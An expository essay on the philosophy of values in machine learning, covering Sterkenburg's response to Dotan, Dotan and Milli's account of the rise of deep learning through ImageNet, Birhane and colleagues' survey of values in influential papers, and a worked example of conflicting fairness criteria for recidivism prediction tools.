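Sterkenburg takes a position between Dotan's critics and her allies, and holds that design choices have epistemic and non-epistemic reasons at once. LeCun's team designed the detectors for accuracy. The most direct measure of accuracy was the share of digits the network misread, but their training method could not use it. The method makes many small adjustments to the weights, guided by how much each reduces the error, and a tiny adjustment usually leaves the number of misread digits unchanged. The team therefore minimised the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones, which responds to tiny adjustments. They also had to choose starting values for the weights. Accuracy did not clearly require either the error measure or the starting values they chose.

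Sterkenburg concludes that judgments of this kind are inevitable in practice, and says this follows more from looking closely at machine learning than from general philosophical argument. This supports a weaker form of Dotan's conclusion. She wanted to show that values enter theory choice regardless of human limitations, but a designer with unlimited computing power could search for the network that misreads the fewest digits. Dotan appears not to have answered Sterkenburg or her other critics in print.

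On the usual definition, computational convenience and a commitment to racial equality are both non-epistemic values. Philosophers disagree about whether to put them in the same category, and Sterkenburg leaves the question open. Even if every step of Dotan's argument succeeded, it would show only that something besides truth helps to select theories, not that this something is political or that the result favours one group over another. Sterkenburg quotes a 2023 textbook by Simon Prince according to which inductive inference makes machine learning models "deeply value-laden", a phrase that a student could easily take to mean more than the argument supports.

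Practical choices can still have social consequences. LeCun's team reported that the network failed on some handwriting styles missing from its training examples. If people who learned to write in another country form their digits differently, such a network could misread their mail more often, even if no one intended it. One has to examine the data and the errors to find out whether it does.

Dotan does argue elsewhere that evidence is political, but she needs other premises. In her Berkeley dissertation, *The Social View of Evidence*, she holds that groups decide through deliberation what counts as evidence for what, and that their norms of deliberation reflect who has power. For example, scientists used to test medicines only on men, which she traces to norms that gave low priority to objections about women's health. She then treats deliberation as a kind of algorithm and infers from NFL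 that no form of it predicts more accurately than every other on all problems, so accuracy alone cannot decide between different groups' norms. The theorem would apply equally well to groups whose norms differed only in how much time they took, so the political part of the conclusion has to come from her account of deliberation.

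## How values shape which machine learning models succeed

Dotan's argument from NFL concerns a choice between hypotheses that fit the same data. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli study a slower kind of choice, in which a whole research field comes to favour one family of models, or "model type", over its rivals. Neural networks are one model type, and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, are another. Dotan and Milli argue that the standard for a "better" model type changed over the history of machine learning, and that this change had political consequences. They are responding to the common account of that history, in which better model types replaced worse ones. Their argument does not use NFL, so the objections to equal weights do not apply to it.

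### Commitment to a model type

Researchers committed to a model type take its success on some problems as a sign that, with more work, it will succeed on many others. This belief affects which problems they work on. When Dotan and Milli wrote, neural networks were good at recognising images but weaker at causal and logical reasoning. Some researchers therefore tried to make neural networks reason, although other model types often handled reasoning problems better.

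Commitment also narrows the search for solutions. If a neural network performs badly, its designer will usually change the number of layers, or the mathematical function between them, before trying a decision tree. Finally, commitment affects which tools people build. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, typically needs large data sets and a lot of computing power, usually from graphics processors (GPUs). As it grew popular, Google and Facebook developed software that made such networks easy to create, and manufacturers designed chips for them. Newcomers then had a practical reason to choose neural networks, whatever the merits of the alternatives.

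Dotan and Milli compare this with two classic accounts of science. Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time extending a shared paradigm to new problems and making it more precise. Imre Lakatos described research programmes, in which scientists protect a core of hypotheses, such as Newton's laws of motion, and revise auxiliary assumptions when a prediction fails. A deep learning researcher can likewise blame a failure on too little data and keep the model type. Dotan and Milli point out that the comparison is limited, because a model type is not a theory and doesn't consist of hypotheses about the world.

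### The ImageNet contest

Their main example is ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million images. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran an annual contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 classes. Nobody entered a deep learning model in the first two years, when the best error rate was 25.8% (in 2011). In 2012 the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning, and it was spreading through universities and companies.

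Dotan and Milli note that deep learning had won contests before AlexNet without the same effect, which suggests that AlexNet's better performance does not fully explain its influence. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision contests with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012. One reason they give for the greater effect of the ImageNet win is the size of the data set. The older and better established PASCAL contest had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet had about 1.46 million images that year. Some researchers had doubted that such a large collection was worth having. After 2012, many came to think that progress would come from larger data sets and more computing power. AlexNet's creators wrote that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

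The change was sharp, judging by the computing power used to train leading models. According to OpenAI figures that Dotan and Milli reproduce, it doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards, so annual growth rose from about 1.4-fold to roughly elevenfold.

Suppose one model type does better with a thousand examples and another does better with a million. A test with either amount of data shows which is better overall only if one has already decided how much data a good method may use. Dotan and Milli conclude that people committed to different model types will disagree about the tests as well as the winners. This resembles Kuhn's claim that rival paradigms are incommensurable, but it is more modest because it requires only that the two sides have different standards. Kuhn also held that supporters of rival paradigms use key terms differently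 and in some sense work in different worlds, and critics mostly attacked his claim about meaning.

The example supports some parts of this argument better than others. ImageNet's organisers did not design the contest for deep learning, and other model types won it twice. AlexNet then beat them on a test that their own supporters had chosen to enter, so a change of standards cannot explain the first victory. It does help explain why that victory mattered so much and why later tests took the form they did. The hope that success on images would carry over to other problems was also a prediction, and it largely came true. The AI systems that were proving long-open conjectures by 2026 rely on neural networks, so the weakness in logical reasoning that Dotan and Milli mention has since been overcome. Nobody can know how well other model types would have done with the same money and effort.

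### Power, privacy and the environment

In the second half of the paper, Dotan and Milli argue that tests requiring a lot of data and computing power carry social and political values. Expensive GPUs favour large companies in rich countries, and everyone else comes to depend on whoever can make or buy them. Dotan and Milli borrow a comparison from Elliott. Vitamin A deficiency blinds or kills hundreds of thousands of poor people a year. One proposed remedy is "golden rice", genetically modified to contain the vitamin, and another is to encourage people to eat local crops already rich in it. Even if the rice were cheap, farmers who adopted it might come to rely on the pesticides and fertilisers used with it. Similarly, cheaper GPUs would make it easier to enter the field, but people would still depend on the suppliers.

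Computing on this scale also uses a great deal of energy, so a test that ignores energy use treats environmental harm as irrelevant. Large data sets create a further barrier to entry, and they threaten privacy when the data are about people. Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later traced computer vision papers to the patents that drew on them, analysing more than 40,000 documents, according to Trinity College Dublin. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and in a random subset of papers and patents, 90% of the papers extracted data about humans, as Nature Asia (2025) reports. This shows a close connection between computer vision and surveillance, but not that deep learning created it, since most of that period came before AlexNet.

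A choice can be "value-laden" because it affects things people value or because values are the reasons for it, a distinction Sterkenburg takes from the philosopher Zina Ward. Dotan and Milli's evidence is mostly about effects. Researchers could have adopted larger tests purely because they expected more accurate models, and the tests would still have helped large companies. Ward thinks it trivial to say that choices with practical consequences affect things people value, but tracing particular effects, as Dotan and Milli do, can still be informative.

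A defender of the value-free ideal could accept nearly all of this. The ideal allows values to influence what scientists work on, and a decision to develop neural networks is largely of that kind. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4% regardless of anyone's politics. Values play a role when someone concludes from that number that neural networks are the best way forward. So the paper is a good reply to people who describe the rise of deep learning as purely objective progress, but it doesn't show that anyone must use non-epistemic values to accept a scientific result.

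The growth rate from the OpenAI figures covers the years up to 2018, but the dependence on computing power has continued. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which access to computing power leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance more computing power. Research groups outside this cycle can still study small or efficient models, but they may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced ones. Fewer people can then check the results, which is a loss even by purely epistemic standards.

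The choice of model type also remains open in some fields. In medical imaging, for example, researchers can adopt foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, found detailed justifications both for using these models in the field and for avoiding them.

### The values in a hundred influential papers

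The ImageNet story is a single case, but in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues, including Dotan, looked for values across the field. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each and annotated more than 3,500 sentences, noting every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added other values as they came across them, ending with a list of 59.

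Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no societal need, and another 17% named one without explaining how the research would help. The remaining 15% gave some justification, but the team judged it rigorous in only 4% of all the papers. One paper discussed possible harm, one mentioned it in passing, and the other 98 did not mention it, including papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

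To check its consistency, the team had two annotators read each of 40 papers. They agreed 87.0% of the time on which values a sentence expressed. This figure overstates their consistency, because most sentences express few of the values on the list, and two people who both leave a value unmarked count as agreeing. The team therefore also reports kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For the values in each paper it was 0.45, which the team calls moderate. It was higher for the questions about social need (0.60) and possible harm (0.79). The broad ranking is therefore fairly secure, but another team might well assign different values to a particular paper.

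Birhane and colleagues deliberately sampled papers that had influenced the field, so their sample doesn't represent ordinary papers and probably exaggerates the role of companies. In 2018/19, 55% of the sampled papers had an author from a company. Earlier work they cite put the share among all papers in 2019 at 30% for ICML and 35% for NeurIPS. The title of *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) states a similar pattern for funding. Within the sample, the share of papers with authors from large technology companies rose from 13% to 47% over the decade. Birhane and colleagues also give a figure of 66% for "big tech", but they describe it once as a share of the companies involved and once as a share of all the papers, so the figures based on author affiliation are safer to use.

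### Do these values centralise power?

Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define and apply the leading values in ways that centralise power. Their clearest example is performance, which the papers measured as the share of correct answers, with every case counting equally. If a program recognises all 95 people from a majority but none of the five from a minority, its accuracy is 95%, and a researcher who reports only that number will miss the failure. Counting every case equally is a choice, and it can harm small groups even if nobody intends it.

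The argument about efficiency is less secure. An efficient method could help a poor laboratory do more with its computers, or it could help a rich company train something larger. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency also valued needing few resources, and none offered evidence that efficiency would help people with little computing power. These findings show how researchers advertised their methods, but learning who benefited would require following the methods into use. The team is more careful about the growing presence of companies, saying only that it is "consistent with" values that centralise power.

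The team also concludes that machine learning is not value-neutral. It defines a value as any property that people consider desirable in a given kind of thing, so accuracy in a model counts. But accuracy is also on Kuhn's list, and the value-free ideal allows it, so finding 59 values in this broad sense doesn't refute the ideal. The way researchers turned performance into a number is stronger evidence against neutrality, because that step favours some people over others and their papers did not discuss it.

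### Later studies

Several studies have since examined the values expressed in other papers. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values, using lists of words that indicate them. Abstracts in computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Those on human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing were less likely than those in traditional computer science to stress novelty and efficiency, and more likely to mention openness. Computing research can therefore have priorities other than those Birhane and colleagues found.

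Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Ethics was the main subject of 5–7% of papers each year. Fairness and discrimination accounted for 1,778 papers, or about 2.6%, so a random hundred would contain two or three on average. Fairness may therefore be an active specialism in the field, even though justice is absent from the hundred most cited papers.

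The finding that 98% of papers ignore possible harm also no longer describes current practice. NeurIPS now has a checklist that asks whether a paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. According to the guidelines reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors who answer "no" should explain why. But authors can answer without much reflection. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "no" and explains that it mentions a benefit but does not address any negative effects.

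Birhane also contributed to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of 94 papers on how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. It found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, though the figure is rough because the annotators often disagreed on this point (kappa = 0.22). It also found that 91% did not specify whose values a system should follow.

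### Fairness and the standards of the field

Most work on fairness examines particular models, for example by checking whether a program makes more mistakes about one group than another. Dotan and Milli argue that such work will not be enough if the problem lies in the standards the field uses to judge all its models. They describe fairness as an explicitly political criterion and suggest that growing interest in it may lead researchers to favour model types other than deep learning.

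They add that accuracy isn't neutral, because people disagree about which information a program may use to achieve it. US law forbids a lender to refuse credit to single people on the ground that they repay less often than married people, even if the data show that they do. A defender of neutrality could answer that accuracy is the same thing regardless of the law, and that the law ranks equality above it. That seems right, but a defender who says this concedes that someone has to decide how to rank accuracy and equality.

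Accuracy cannot determine which model to choose. Suppose, for example, courts are choosing between two tools that predict who will commit another crime. Group A has 100 people, of whom 50 will reoffend, and group B has 100, of whom 20 will. In both groups, the first tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend and 20% of those who won't. The second tool flags fewer people.

| | Tool 1, group A | Tool 1, group B | Tool 2, group A | Tool 2, group B |
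|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 32 of 50 | 8 of 20 |
| Others flagged | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 | 8 of 50 | 2 of 80 |
| Flags that are right | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| People classified correctly | 80 | 80 | 74 | 86 |

With the first tool, people who will not reoffend are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either group. But a flag is correct 80% of the time in group A and only 50% of the time in group B, so a judge who treats all flags alike will be too harsh on group B. With the second tool, a flag is correct 80% of the time in both groups, but 16% of the people in group A who will not reoffend are flagged, compared with 2.5% in group B. Each tool meets one standard of fairness and fails the other, and both classify 160 of the 200 people correctly.

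A better tool of the first kind would not necessarily escape the conflict. If a tool flags a share *t* of reoffenders and a share *f* of the others, and a share *b* of the group reoffends, then

share of flags that are right = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups and neither is zero, the result is higher in the group with the higher *b*. Except for a useless tool that flags no reoffenders, both standards can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Sterkenburg cites a dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending. Critics charged that its error rates differed between groups, while later work showed that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in each group.

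Johnson suggests that fairness criteria can be among the assumptions that let an algorithm generalise beyond its data. Sterkenburg prefers to treat them as part of the goal of learning. On this view, designers first decide what they want, such as an accurate tool with equal error rates, and the problem of insufficient evidence arises only when they try to find a model that achieves it. The example supports Sterkenburg. More data would give the courts better estimates of the numbers in the table, but would not settle which kind of unfairness is worse. If so, values are needed to choose a fairness criterion for reasons other than underdetermination, and they would still be needed even if every objection to Dotan's use of NFL succeeded. Sterkenburg accepts, however, that the two stages are hard to separate in practice, since designers can build a fairness criterion into the quantity that an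 algorithm minimises during training.

The example also illustrates Dotan and Milli's point about standards. In a contest judged on overall accuracy, the two tools would tie, and a team that gave up a few correct answers to make its tool fairer would lose. Some researchers have proposed changing what the field rewards. Dotan and Milli cite a 2019 proposal from the Allen Institute for AI to report accuracy along with the computing power needed to reach it. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) proposes giving credit to researchers who put machine learning to practical use without inventing a new method. Such reforms raise the question of who should set the standards. Dotan and Milli mention the philosopher Philip Kitcher's view that laypeople should have a say in which problems scientists pursue. They ask whether laypeople should also have a say in how model types are judged,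 but do not answer.
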